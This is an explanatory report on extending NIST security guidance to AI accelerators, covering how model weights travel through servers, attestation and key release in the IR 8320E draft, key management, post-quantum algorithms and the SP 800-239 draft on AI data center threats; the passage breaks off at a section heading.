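# Extending NIST guidance to the security of AI accelerators

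## What accelerator-level security means and the case for NIST guidance

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI models require. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), which are the best-known kind, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon's Trainium chips. Accelerators do most of the computation in inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. This requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. An attacker who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Altering the weights can change what the model does for everyone else who uses it. Accelerator-level security means protecting the weights, and the user data that the model processes, on the chip and its connections as well as on the server around it.

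The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes security guidance that federal agencies follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. Until 2026, its series on hardware security covered servers and their central processors (CPUs) but had very little on accelerators. How much this gap matters depends on what happens to an AI model's weights between the time they are read from disk and the time the model finishes its answer.

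### The path of weights through a server

Model weights begin as ordinary files. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI pointed out that these files are harder to guard than other valuable secrets because nearly all their usefulness comes from being online. A certificate authority can keep its root key offline and split it among several custodians, and a cryptocurrency owner can keep keys in an offline wallet. But a company that sells access to a model has to decrypt the weights and keep them on machines that answer requests from the public.

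The files are first kept in storage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes several storage tiers, including cheap object storage for bulk data and local disks for data that must arrive quickly. Anyone with the right storage credentials can copy a file, and a technician can steal a disk. Encrypting the file protects against both, provided the key is kept elsewhere.

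To start the model, software on the server reads the file into the CPU's main memory and, in an ordinary setup, decrypts it there. More parties can then read it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Elsie Jang's explainer on security for AI chips, names the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that lets several virtual machines share one server) and the cloud provider's administrative tools. An attacker who takes over any one of these can read the memory, as can an employee who already runs them. Someone with physical access to the server may also attack the memory modules directly, a threat that *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) lists alongside the software attacks.

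The weights travel from main memory to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on cards. A device spliced into that connection could record them. A card with tampered firmware could also record them if the server lets it read memory it should not have access to.

The weights then go into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that shares a package with the accelerator. They stay there because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerator often has to load the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Memory further away is too slow for this. A usable copy therefore remains in HBM for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. The driver software on the host and anyone with debugging access can read that copy unless the chip blocks them.

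A large model adds one more stretch to the path data travels, because its weights don't fit on a single accelerator. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 400 GB in the 8-bit format FP8, which uses one byte per parameter. If each accelerator has 80 GB of HBM, the operator needs at least 400 / 80 = 5 of them to hold the weights. Those five would have no room for the cache of users' conversations or for intermediate results, so a real deployment needs more. In a 16-bit format, the weights take up 800 GB and the minimum rises to ten accelerators.

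Because no single chip holds the whole model, the accelerators have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, over links such as NVLink inside a rack and InfiniBand between racks. Those results carry the users' data and also reveal something about the weights. Suppose one part of the model multiplies an input vector *x* by an *n* × *n* matrix *W* and sends on *y* = *Wx*. An eavesdropper who records *n* linearly independent inputs and their outputs can solve for *W*. Real models put nonlinear steps between the matrices and round their numbers, which makes recovery much harder than in this example. Still, a design that encrypts everything except the links between accelerators remains open to attack, and a model spread across five or more chips cannot run without those links.

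### Data in use, trusted execution and attestation

Security engineers classify data as at rest, in transit or in use. Model weights are at rest when stored on disk, in transit when moving over PCIe, NVLink or InfiniBand, and in use when held in main memory or HBM while a processor computes on them. Encryption is routine for data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily cannot compute on encrypted numbers, so the weights must exist unencrypted somewhere.

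The usual answer is confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as protecting data in use by doing the computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware isolates the TEE so that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or change what is inside. Jang breaks this down into three guarantees: outsiders cannot see the data, alter it, or alter the code that processes it. Outside code can reach a TEE only through interfaces provided by the TEE's designer, and Bartock and colleagues advise keeping these to the minimum the task requires.

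A TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, that base includes the hypervisor, the operating system and, in effect, the provider's staff. A TEE removes these, leaving the processor, its firmware and the code inside the TEE. Extending the protection to an accelerator adds that chip, its firmware and whoever makes them to the base.

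An outside party still has to verify that a remote machine has a working TEE. Verification begins with a root of trust, the hardware component on which all later checks depend. Bartock and colleagues want it to be as small as possible because nothing else can check it. They also note a trade-off in how it is stored. A root of trust in permanent read-only memory is hard to tamper with, but the maker may be unable to patch a bug in it. If it is stored entirely in firmware, the maker can patch it, but an attacker can also rewrite it.

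The root of trust takes the first measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, a short fingerprint that comes out different if anyone changes the original. Each module in the startup process measures the next one before handing over control, which gives a chain of trust. On many servers a small security chip, the trusted platform module, records the results in a register by this rule:

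new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means joining the two strings. The final value therefore depends on every module and on their order. A malicious module cannot remove its own trace, because the module before it wrote the measurement down before the malicious one ran.

Attestation turns these records into evidence for an outsider. It has three roles:

1. The attester is the machine that has to prove itself. Its TEE generates a pair of keys, and the hardware signs a statement with the measurements and the public key in it.
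2. The verifier checks the signature, which leads back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
3. The relying party, for instance the owner of the weights, decides on the strength of the verifier's result what to release. If it releases a secret, it encrypts it with the attester's public key, so that only the TEE can open it.

The division of labor varies. In the 2022 report by Bartock and colleagues, the relying party checks the signature itself. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a later draft in the same series, describes a remote verifier that can pass on its findings. Splitting the roles is convenient when there are thousands of machines, but the owner of the weights then has to trust whoever runs the verifier. If the chip's maker runs it, the owner has to trust the maker for both the chip and its verification.

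Accelerators complicate this further because the CPU's evidence describes only the CPU's side of the server. In the example above, the 400 GB of weights are going to five other chips. A relying party that wants to know where its weights will end up needs evidence from each of those chips and proof that all five are attached to the machine it is talking to. Even then, a matching measurement shows only which code is running, and that code may still have flaws.

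### NIST's kinds of document

"A NIST standard" can mean several kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. An interagency report (IR) explains a technology or describes a prototype and is not binding. A special publication in the 800 series (SP 800) contains guidelines on information security. NIST writes these mainly for federal agencies, but everyone else may use them voluntarily, according to the front matter of Guo and Tomlinson's draft. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls, for one kind of system; SP 800-234 does this for high-performance computing. The Secretary of Commerce can make Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), such as the FIPS 140 requirements for cryptographic modules, mandatory for federal agencies. None of these documents apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge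 of those systems agree.

### The gap before 2026

NIST addresses hardware security in its IR 8320 series, which builds on the 2022 report IR 8320 by Bartock and colleagues. NIST describes the companion reports IR 8320A, 8320B and 8320C as blueprints, meaning example implementations that others can copy. They cover platforms for containers (packaged applications that share one operating system), the policies that govern those platforms, and machine identities, the secret keys and certificates that servers use to recognize each other.

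IR 8320D, *Hardware Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), followed in February 2023 and was the first of the series to make confidential computing its main subject. It describes a prototype that keeps a server's secret key inside an enclave of Intel SGX, a TEE in the CPU, so that the key never sits in regular memory. The prototype uses a TEE because the older remedy, a dedicated hardware security module attached to the server or reached over the network, suits neither shared clouds nor workloads that move from host to host. This design suits keys better than model weights, because a key takes up a few kilobytes at most and is used by the same CPU that guards it, while weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and are used by other chips.

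Five months later, in July 2023, NVIDIA shipped the H100, the first GPU with confidential computing. General availability followed in 2024. CPUs had offered similar features for years. Jang dates Arm's TrustZone to 2004, Intel's SGX to 2015 and AMD's SEV to 2017.

In May 2024 OpenAI published a list of six security measures for AI infrastructure, the first of which was trusted computing for accelerators. It wanted GPUs to be able to attest cryptographically that they are genuine and unmodified. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, so that an attacker who breaks into the host or storage system gets only ciphertext. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that developers can encrypt weights for particular GPUs and users can encrypt requests for the chips that will serve them. OpenAI acknowledged that the technology was "still nascent",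 that CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless. It also expected AI-specific security standards to join the existing ones from NIST and other bodies.

Nearly three years after the February 2023 draft, Jang observed that the IR 8320 series covered platforms and TEEs based on CPUs and virtual machines, but not accelerators. She attributed the gap to timing, since NIST wrote the draft months before there was a confidential GPU. The problem had grown since then. Anthropic was running its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI had announced deals with Broadcom and AMD. One developer's weights could therefore sit on several chips with different security designs, and a thief would naturally try the weakest. Jang proposed that NIST extend its guidance to model weights, inference infrastructure and key management at the accelerator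 level. This would give the field "a shared technical vocabulary" and give the US program for exporting AI systems specific guidance to cite when it asks applicants for security measures.

Jang reads the series correctly. Bartock and colleagues limited the 2022 report to servers. Their glossary defines "cryptographic accelerator", a coprocessor that speeds up encryption, but their list of acronyms doesn't include GPU. They mention accelerator cards as parts whose firmware an attacker might modify, but nobody in 2022 was treating the cards as the place where the secret is. If anything, Jang is generous to NIST when she calls the 2023 text, Bartock and colleagues' IR 8320D, guidance, because as of late May 2026 NIST's website still listed it only as an initial public draft.

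Timing is a weaker explanation for why NIST left out accelerators. Jang herself reports from an October 2025 workshop that NVIDIA had begun researching confidential GPUs about six years earlier, after one customer asked for them. NIST could not have built a prototype on a chip that nobody sold yet, but it could have named accelerators as an open problem.

Shared terms could help, although they would not themselves prevent theft, because existing definitions of confidential computing give conflicting answers about real products. According to Jang, the H100 protects the data in its memory by controlling access to it and does not encrypt that memory at run time. The consortium's definition requires an attested, hardware-based TEE, which leaves room for such a design. NIST's 2022 glossary instead refers to hardware features that isolate and process *encrypted* data in memory, which, read literally,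 excludes the H100's HBM. The glossary entry does not mention attestation, so a chip that encrypts its memory but provides no attestation might qualify. A buyer who writes "confidential computing" into a contract could end up with either chip. Better terms would separate the points on which the two chips differ, such as whether HBM is encrypted, and would also specify who generates and holds the key, whether the links between accelerators count, and how much of the chip's firmware the attestation evidence covers.

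Moving early also carries a risk, because detailed requirements written around one vendor's first-generation accelerators could lock in their limitations. OpenAI's caution about immature technology applies to standards as much as to chips. This seems a better argument against a binding standard than against an interagency report, which NIST can revise without forcing anyone to replace hardware. The case for agreed definitions therefore looks stronger at this stage than the case for fixed requirements, although buyers who must decide which data centers may hold frontier weights will eventually want requirements.

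Two NIST drafts have narrowed the gap since Jang wrote. In May 2026, Bartock and colleagues showed how to encrypt an AI model and release its key to a verified machine, though the TEE in their example is still in an Intel CPU. In July, Guo and Tomlinson analyzed the threats to AI data centers, including their accelerators and HBM.

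## NIST's 2026 draft on confidential computing: releasing a model's key to a verified machine

IR 8320E, a draft NIST published on May 29, 2026, covers how to decide which machine may have the key to an encrypted AI model. The owner encrypts the model before uploading it to a cloud. A service then releases the key only to a virtual machine whose attestation shows that it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Bartock and colleagues built a working prototype, and most of their report explains how to reproduce it. They used Intel products for nearly every part, and one of the three authors works at Intel, but they say other products could do the same job.

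The comment period for the draft by Bartock and colleagues closed on July 13. In late August, NIST's page for the draft still offered only the initial version. No final report or published comments seem to have appeared since.

### The four stages

In Stage 0, the customer rents a virtual machine that can run in a TEE. The prototype uses a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud with Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a CPU feature that isolates a whole virtual machine from the host. The customer can check that TDX is on by looking for a line in the machine's startup log. This check gives anyone else little assurance, because a compromised machine could print the same line.

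Stage 1 therefore adds a remote verifier. The CPU produces a signed report, called a quote, with measurements of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code. The prototype's verifier is Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks the quote and returns a signed attestation token.

Stage 2 sets up the relying party, here a program called the Intel Key Broker Service. It holds a policy for what a token must contain before the broker releases a key. A separate key management system stores the keys. In Stage 3, the virtual machine presents its token, receives the key, decrypts the model and runs it.

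In the draft, Bartock and colleagues call the same prototype both a "passport" flow and a "background check" flow within two pages, although the steps they describe are those of a passport flow. In a passport flow, the machine fetches a token from the verifier and takes it to the relying party. In a background check flow, the machine gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. The difference affects who sees the evidence and who must be online when a machine starts, so a later version ought to settle which flow is meant.

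### Following the keys

Appendix A of the draft involves four keys. Call the model's decryption key *K*. The workload (the program that will run the model) has an RSA key pair, with a public key *pk* that anyone may see and a private key *sk* that it keeps to itself. The broker adds a temporary key, the symmetric wrapping key or *SWK*. They come into play in this order:

1. The workload generates *pk* and *sk* inside the TEE and attaches *pk* to its request for a token.
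2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a token that contains both the measurements and *pk*.
3. The workload sends the token to the broker and requests *K*.
4. The broker compares the values in the token with the reference values in its policy. If they all match, it requests *K* from the key management system, which applies a policy of its own before handing *K* over. The broker then generates *SWK*, encrypts *K* with it, and encrypts *SWK* with *pk*.
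5. The workload recovers *SWK* with *sk*, then *K* with *SWK*, and decrypts the model with *K*.

The broker's reply in step 4 thus has two parts:

RSA(*pk*, *SWK*) and AES(*SWK*, *K*)

The two layers are there because RSA can encrypt only short messages, while AES, the standard symmetric cipher, can encrypt a secret of any length.

The security of the exchange depends on *pk* being inside the token. A TDX report has 64 bytes for custom data, which is too small for an RSA public key but large enough for a hash of one. Because the hardware signs the report, an attacker cannot substitute another public key without invalidating the signature. An attacker who steals the token and presents it to the broker gets a reply that only the original TEE can decrypt.

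The key management system's policy adds protection if it checks something the broker's policy doesn't. Bartock and colleagues describe the two policies as independent but don't specify what the key management system's policy should check. If it only checks that the request comes from the broker, an attacker who takes over the broker can obtain every key the broker is allowed to request. The broker also has to handle *K* unencrypted, because it encrypts *K* anew for each workload. It therefore needs protection about as strong as the workload's, but the prototype runs it in an ordinary software container.

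The main text also appears to contain an error. Its list of provisioning steps ends with encrypting the model "with the private key", which would let anyone with the matching public key decrypt it. Appendix A describes a sounder design, in which the RSA key pair protects only the delivery of *K*.

### A request that succeeds and one that fails

Appendix E of the draft shows a successful run. The model estimates a patient's diabetes risk from eight values, including blood glucose, body mass index and age. A script has the workload obtain a token, exchange it for *K* and decrypt the model. It then submits data for a sample 37-year-old patient with a glucose value of 128 and a body mass index of 36.5, and the model returns "high-risk". Finally, the script clears the decrypted model from memory.

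Suppose an intruder has added a program to the virtual machine's disk image that copies any decrypted model to an outside server. The machine still runs on a real Intel CPU with TDX enabled, so its quote carries a valid signature and the verifier can still issue a token. But if the startup chain measures the added program, one of the measurements in that token will differ from the expected value. The broker finds the mismatch in step 4 and never contacts the key management system, so the intruder doesn't get the key and the model stays encrypted.

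Appendix E doesn't include a refused run. The policy printed in the draft has two entries. One requires the attestation to come from TDX, and the other sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to false, although the accompanying text describes the policy as requiring an up-to-date trusted computing base. The policy lists no reference measurements, so the intruder's machine would apparently pass. In its announcement, NIST calls the draft by Bartock and colleagues a blueprint for the security community, but a reader who copied this policy would check little beyond the type of TEE.

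A policy with reference measurements has to be kept up to date, because a security patch changes a measurement just as malware does. The owner has to add the new expected value before installing the patch, or the patched machines will get no key. Once every machine is patched, the owner has to remove the old value, or an attacker could start the old version and exploit the flaw the patch fixed.

### Shortcuts in the demonstration

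Bartock and colleagues mark several parts of the prototype as unsuitable for production. The prototype stores passwords and access keys in unencrypted settings files, which they say is "only" to make the demonstration easy to configure. They advise deleting the broker's file after setup. The workload also skips verification of the broker's TLS certificate, the credential that proves a server's identity on an encrypted connection, because no outside authority has signed the one used in the demonstration.

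Skipping that check puts the model's integrity at risk. An impostor who can also replace the encrypted file could send its own key, and the workload would then decrypt and run a different model. Skipping it doesn't immediately expose *K*, since an impostor who relays the broker's reply still cannot open that reply.

A more serious shortcut is that the machine that must qualify for the key also sets the conditions for its release. The workload's settings file includes the broker's administrator name and password, and the workload's startup script uses them to create the release policy, register the key and encrypt the model. An attacker who read that file could loosen the policy rather than defeat the attestation. Bartock and colleagues do note that in production a system administrator would carry out these steps before uploading anything. NIST could make this clearer by stating that the administrator's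 credentials must never reach the workload.

### What happens when the model needs a GPU

The prototype does not attest an accelerator. The only hardware evidence in Appendix E is the attestation quote from the Intel CPU, and the draft elsewhere describes TEEs as isolated regions of memory "within a CPU". The demonstration does not need an accelerator because its model is tiny. The file name suggests a linear regression, which would need about nine parameters for the model's eight inputs.

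For the 400 GB model from the earlier example, which is spread over at least five accelerators, the workflow runs as before until step 5, when the virtual machine has the decrypted weights in its own protected memory. Its software then has to copy them to the accelerators. The token would be the same whether those were five GPUs with confidential computing switched on, five with it switched off, or four GPUs and a rogue card, so the broker would release *K* in every case.

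This makes the draft a poor guide for accelerators as it stands, but its pattern of verifier, broker and wrapped key still applies to them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses this pattern with CPU TEEs and confidential GPUs, in which a key broker releases the model's key after remote attestation. NIST would have to add guidance on the evidence the broker receives and on how the key is managed before and after its release.

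### Evidence for the whole machine

A proposal from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA shows what fuller evidence could look like. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a single token for a TDX virtual machine in Azure and all the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it. The token has separate entries for the CPU, the virtual machine's software and each GPU. The relying party releases a secret only if every component passes and the verifier has established that they belong together.

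Separate tokens would not be enough, because an attacker could present good evidence from a CPU in one server and a GPU in another while sending the weights to a third machine. The proposed token therefore has a field that records whether all the components are provably bound to one another, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The field is optional, but a NIST standard could require it and treat "unknown" as a failure.

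The token also carries a temporary public key for delivering secrets, like *pk* in NIST's prototype. In Kostal and colleagues' example, this key belongs to the virtual machine. The owner of the weights encrypts *K* for the virtual machine and relies on the binding between components to keep the weights within the verified group. Encrypting the weights for particular GPUs, as OpenAI proposed, would keep the decrypted weights out of the virtual machine's memory, but each accelerator would need its own decryption key.

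Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of components stays fixed after startup. Adding another GPU breaks this assumption, so the system must block the addition or attest everything again. They also assume that each GPU keeps the released secrets to itself, and they treat sharing confidential data over NVLink as not allowed. This rules out the 400 GB model, which cannot run without such links. The restriction may be a reasonable simplification for a first version, but it excludes the largest models, which thieves want most.

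At least some of the missing evidence about links is available. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch* announces software that collects attestation evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs and from its NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. A token for a large model could include an entry for each switch. It would also have to show that encryption or equivalent protection covers the traffic between the chips, because an attacker could still tap a genuine switch.

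A relying party also has to check more than the overall verdict at the top of the token. In the printed example, that verdict is "affirming", the favorable result, although the CPU's entry lists its trusted computing base as out of date and cites two Intel security advisories. The GPU's verdict is also "affirming", although two of its measurements, one of them for firmware, have no corresponding reference values. The example only illustrates the format, so it is weak evidence of how a real verifier would behave, but a broker that read only the verdict would release *K* in this case. NIST could define what a favorable verdict means, or require brokers to check firmware versions and unmatched measurements themselves.

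The proposal has no formal standing so far. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists the document by Kostal and colleagues as an individual draft that no working group has adopted. The draft covers only one cloud, one kind of CPU and one vendor's GPUs, and others want broader standards. The Confidential Computing Consortium has urged the British government to help standardize attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA, and has asked NIST to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI". NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists common terms and interoperable trust models among the priorities of participants in a NIST workshop in January 2026.

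### The life of a model's key

IR 8320E covers the release of a key but has little on what comes before or after, for which NIST's general guidance is SP 800-57. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) is a draft of the sixth revision of Part 1 of that guidance, and comments on it closed in February 2026. Revision 5, from 2020, remains the version to follow until NIST finishes the new one, as the consultancy Encryption Consulting points out.

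SP 800-57 gives each type of key a cryptoperiod, the time during which someone may use it. Barker and Barker call their figures rough, and base them more on the chance that someone will get at the key than on the strength of the cipher. They don't discuss model weights, but the keys in an accelerator deployment fit their categories fairly well:

| Key | Closest type in the draft of SP 800-57 | Suggested limit |
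|---|---|---|
| *K*, which encrypts the weights | Symmetric key for data at rest | A limited amount of data; kept for as long as the weights must stay secret or available |
| The key that protects *K* in storage | Symmetric key-wrapping key for storage | A limited number of keys |
| *SWK* | Key-wrapping key for a single session | One session |
| *pk* and *sk* | Key-transport pair | No more than two years |
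| Keys for heavy traffic between chips | Symmetric key for data in transit | About a day or a week |
| The verifier's key for signing tokens | Private signature key | One to three years |

**Generation and storage.** Barker and Barker recommend limiting how much data one key protects, for example to a single file. A developer could do this by giving each part of the model its own key. If the weights were split into five equal parts, a thief who obtained one key would get only a fifth of them, and the extra keys would take up almost no space. The owner of the weights should generate *K* in hardware that meets NIST's requirements for cryptographic modules and store it only in wrapped form. NIST is also revising its advice on key generation. *Call for comments* (Silberg, 2026) announced a draft with more ways to derive key pairs.

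Rotating the key that wraps *K* takes little work, because the operator only has to re-encrypt a few bytes. Rotating *K* itself means re-encrypting the whole 400 GB file. Even then, an attacker who copied the old file and later obtains the old key can still read the weights, which rotation does not change. Regular rotation therefore protects a model less than it protects a stream of new messages, but it does limit how many model versions a stolen key can open, provided each version gets a new key. The guideline allows the RSA pair to last up to two years, but a workload can easily generate a new pair for every request and destroy *sk* afterwards, so that nobody who breaks in later can open an old reply.

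**Revocation after a firmware flaw.** Suppose researchers find a flaw in an accelerator's firmware that lets the host read HBM. Barker and Barker require an organization to revoke a compromised key, stop encrypting with it and notify everyone who relies on it. For an accelerator this is only part of the work, because *K* may be uncompromised while thousands of chips have become unfit to receive it. The operator also has to:

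1. raise the minimum firmware version in the broker's policy, so that unpatched machines get no more keys;
2. reject tokens issued before the change;
3. attest every running machine again, and stop those that fail;
4. assess whether anyone used the flaw, and replace *K* if so.

Step 2 matters because a token can remain valid after the machine's state has changed. The example token from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours and would continue to attest to the flawed firmware during that time. Step 3 matters even more, because a broker cannot take back a key it has released, and the weights may stay in HBM for weeks. In July, MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, and three partners released a draft framework for continuously verifying such systems. The proposed token includes the revocation status of the GPU's certificates, which would let a vendor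 withdraw trust from individual chips.

The argument for leniency is that an operator could lose most of its service in an afternoon if brokers rejected every machine with outdated firmware as soon as a vendor published an update. But the setting in IR 8320E would ignore outdated firmware permanently, which is too lenient. A standard could allow a grace period based on how serious the flaw is, with none for flaws that expose weights or attestation keys.

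**Destruction.** Barker and Barker require every copy of a secret key to be destroyed beyond recovery once nobody needs it. They warn that ordinary deletion may not be enough and that keys kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in". The workload could destroy *K* as soon as it has decrypted the weights, which would also usefully force it to pass attestation again at every restart. The decrypted weights are as valuable as the key, so the operator must also clear the virtual machine's memory and each accelerator's HBM before another customer uses them or a technician removes them. NIST's prototype clears the model from the virtual machine. An accelerator standard would need an equivalent step for each chip, preferably with signed evidence that the chip was cleared.

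NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the roles in a confidential AI service and limits what each may hold or access. The platform operator, who runs the servers, should have no access to unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The supplier of the confidential computing software should not hold production keys unless it openly runs the key-release service. NIST's prototype has none of this separation. Its CPU feature, verifier and broker also all come from Intel, so a failure there could undermine the evidence, its verification and the decision to release the key. A standard could require at least the broker to belong to the owner of the weights or to someone independent of the cloud provider. Barker and Barker add that operators must be able to trace any access to an unencrypted key to the person, device or program responsible.

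**Recovery.** Keeping more copies of a key makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Losing the only key to encrypted data usually means losing the data, so Barker and Barker call it prudent to keep backups. A model developer may have another protected copy of the weights in its own facility that it could encrypt under a new key, so it has less need for extra copies of *K*. The bigger risk is an outage, since no machine can restart if the verifier, broker or key management system is down. Operators need spare instances of these services and a rule that nobody may bypass attestation during an emergency, when people will be most tempted to do so.

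### Post-quantum algorithms

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA. An attacker might therefore record the broker's reply and copy the encrypted weights today, then wait for such a computer. The attacker could then recover *SWK* from the reply, use *SWK* to recover *K*, and use *K* to decrypt the weights. The attacker would also have to break the TLS encryption protecting the reply, which may be equally vulnerable.

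NIST approved three replacement standards in 2024, and Barker and Barker include them in their draft of SP 800-57. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, a method for establishing a shared secret. FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 specify digital signatures. ML-KEM fits the key-release workflow with few changes. The workload generates an encapsulation key *ek*, which is public, and a decapsulation key *dk*, which is secret. It puts *ek* in the token where *pk* used to be. The broker then computes

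(*c*, *S*) = Encapsulate(*ek*)

and sends *c* together with AES(*S*, *K*). The workload computes *S* = Decapsulate(*dk*, *c*) and uses *S* to recover *K*. The shared secret *S* takes the place of *SWK*. If the workload generates the pair for a single exchange, the draft of SP 800-57 requires it to destroy *dk* as soon as possible afterwards.

The urgency depends on how long the weights will matter. A model that competitors will overtake in three years is a poor target for an attacker who may have to wait fifteen, although its weights could still be dangerous if they encode something like weapons expertise. Users' prompts are a stronger reason to hurry, because they can contain medical or legal secrets that stay sensitive for decades, and an attacker can record the connections that carry them in the same way.

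A signature on a token only has to resist forgery until the broker has made its decision, so a future attacker could not use recordings of old tokens. But the signing keys are built into chips that stay in service for years. The GPU in the example by Kostal and colleagues signs with an elliptic-curve key, which a quantum computer could also break, and the root of its certificate chain is valid until 2036. If the chip's maker cannot change the signature method with a firmware update, the operator would eventually have to replace the hardware, so buyers have good reason to ask whether it can before ordering chips.

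The timetable is less settled than the algorithms. Barker and Barker removed the approval dates from SP 800-57 and refer readers to SP 800-131A instead. In April 2026, NIST's *Key Management* page still listed the revision of SP 800-131A as a draft, a year and a half after its release. An accelerator standard could already require new systems to use ML-KEM to deliver model keys, but it would have to leave the date for retiring RSA to SP 800-131A.

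## NIST's 2026 draft on AI data center security

NIST published SP 800-239 as a draft on July 27, 2026. It covers accelerators and the storage, networks and management systems around them, all of which the key-release prototype leaves out. Yang Guo of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which produces the SP 800 series, wrote it with Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. As a first step towards these, Guo and Tomlinson analyze threats and make some basic recommendations, and NIST can later build guidelines on this work.

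### Four zones and what lies outside them

The layout comes from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing (HPC), the use of supercomputers to run large scientific simulations. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divided such a system into four zones, partly to establish a shared vocabulary. Guo (2024) explained in *NIST HPC Security Working Group* that institutions with supercomputers often work in silos and consider some of their security information too sensitive to publish.

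For the 400 GB model on five accelerators, the zones in an AI data center would divide up as follows:

- The **data storage zone** holds the encrypted file of weights.
- The **computing zone** contains the five accelerators, their HBM, the servers that host them and the links between them.
- The **access zone** has an AI gateway, which receives users' prompts, passes them to a server and returns the answers. Separate machines in this zone move large datasets in and out.
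- The **management zone** is where administrators configure the machines and where a security team watches the logs.

Guo and Tomlinson don't say where a key broker or verifier belongs. If it were in the management zone, which seems the natural place, the operator's administrators would control the service that is supposed to keep the weights from them. A broker run by the owner of the weights would have to be outside all four zones.

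The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel. Guo and Tomlinson leave these to a "correlative initiative", which they don't name or date. They also mention a separate effort on power and cooling systems. NIST does not seem to have published anything from either.

This boundary is awkward for accelerators. If a technician splices a recording device into a link, that is a problem of personnel and building security, but the link is in the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson discuss tampered hardware and disloyal employees as threats, and they count autonomous AI agents as insiders, but their recommendations have no section on vetting suppliers or staff.

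### Differences from a supercomputer

NIST hopes to reuse its supercomputer controls, so how much it will have to rewrite depends on how AI data centers differ from supercomputers. A supercomputer mostly serves people with accounts, while an AI gateway may take requests from the public. Guo and Tomlinson therefore expect more monitoring at the gateway, and say some high-security data centers could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. They don't suggest a figure, but a low limit would greatly slow the theft of weights. The 400 GB file (3.2 trillion bits) takes a little over five minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and 3.7 days at 10 megabits per second. A limit that low would also block legitimate transfers of large datasets, which would need a separate, closely monitored route.

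Hardware also fails more often at this scale, daily and sometimes hourly according to Guo and Tomlinson. An operator who keeps replacing accelerators cannot assume, as Kostal and colleagues did, that the set of attested components is fixed. The operator needs a quick way to attest each new chip and bind it to the others.

The chips themselves vary more. Guo and Tomlinson list GPUs, TPUs, Trainium, neural processing units and language processing units, and note that these differ in design goals and technology. They don't compare the chips' security features, although a common standard would depend on those features.

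### Threats to the chips and their firmware

The draft's section on accelerator vulnerabilities is one paragraph long and gives two examples. In the first, the operator fails to clear a chip's memory after a task, so the next customer on that chip can read what remains. The second is a Rowhammer attack, which induces errors in a GPU's memory and can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson also warn about attackers who intercept traffic between data centers, but they don't raise the same concern about links between accelerators within a data center.

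Some chips corrupt data without any attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe accelerators that return wrong results because of manufacturing defects and report no error. An operator might not be able to tell a defective chip from a successful Rowhammer attack. Google handles defects with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, and some of those measures might also catch deliberate faults.

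Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data center. Their main example is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine from a distance. It works independently of the operating system, and it can change startup settings and install firmware. An attack through it could proceed like this:

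1. The attacker steals a BMC password or exploits a flaw in its remote interface.
2. The attacker uses the BMC to replace the server's UEFI firmware, the code that starts the operating system.
3. The operator notices something wrong, reinstalls the operating system and replaces the disk, but the malicious firmware is stored on the motherboard and survives.

A customer who rents a whole server without a hypervisor may be able to start at step 2 and leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. Attestation can expose the change if it covers the UEFI firmware. The BMC and the accelerators run their own firmware, which also needs to be attested. Guo and Tomlinson name GPUs and network cards among the components at risk, but give details only for the BMC and UEFI.

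The draft also argues that operators have less time to patch because attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws much sooner than they used to. It says the average time to exploitation has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018", but this figure is hard to use because it has no unit.

### Users, model owners and operators

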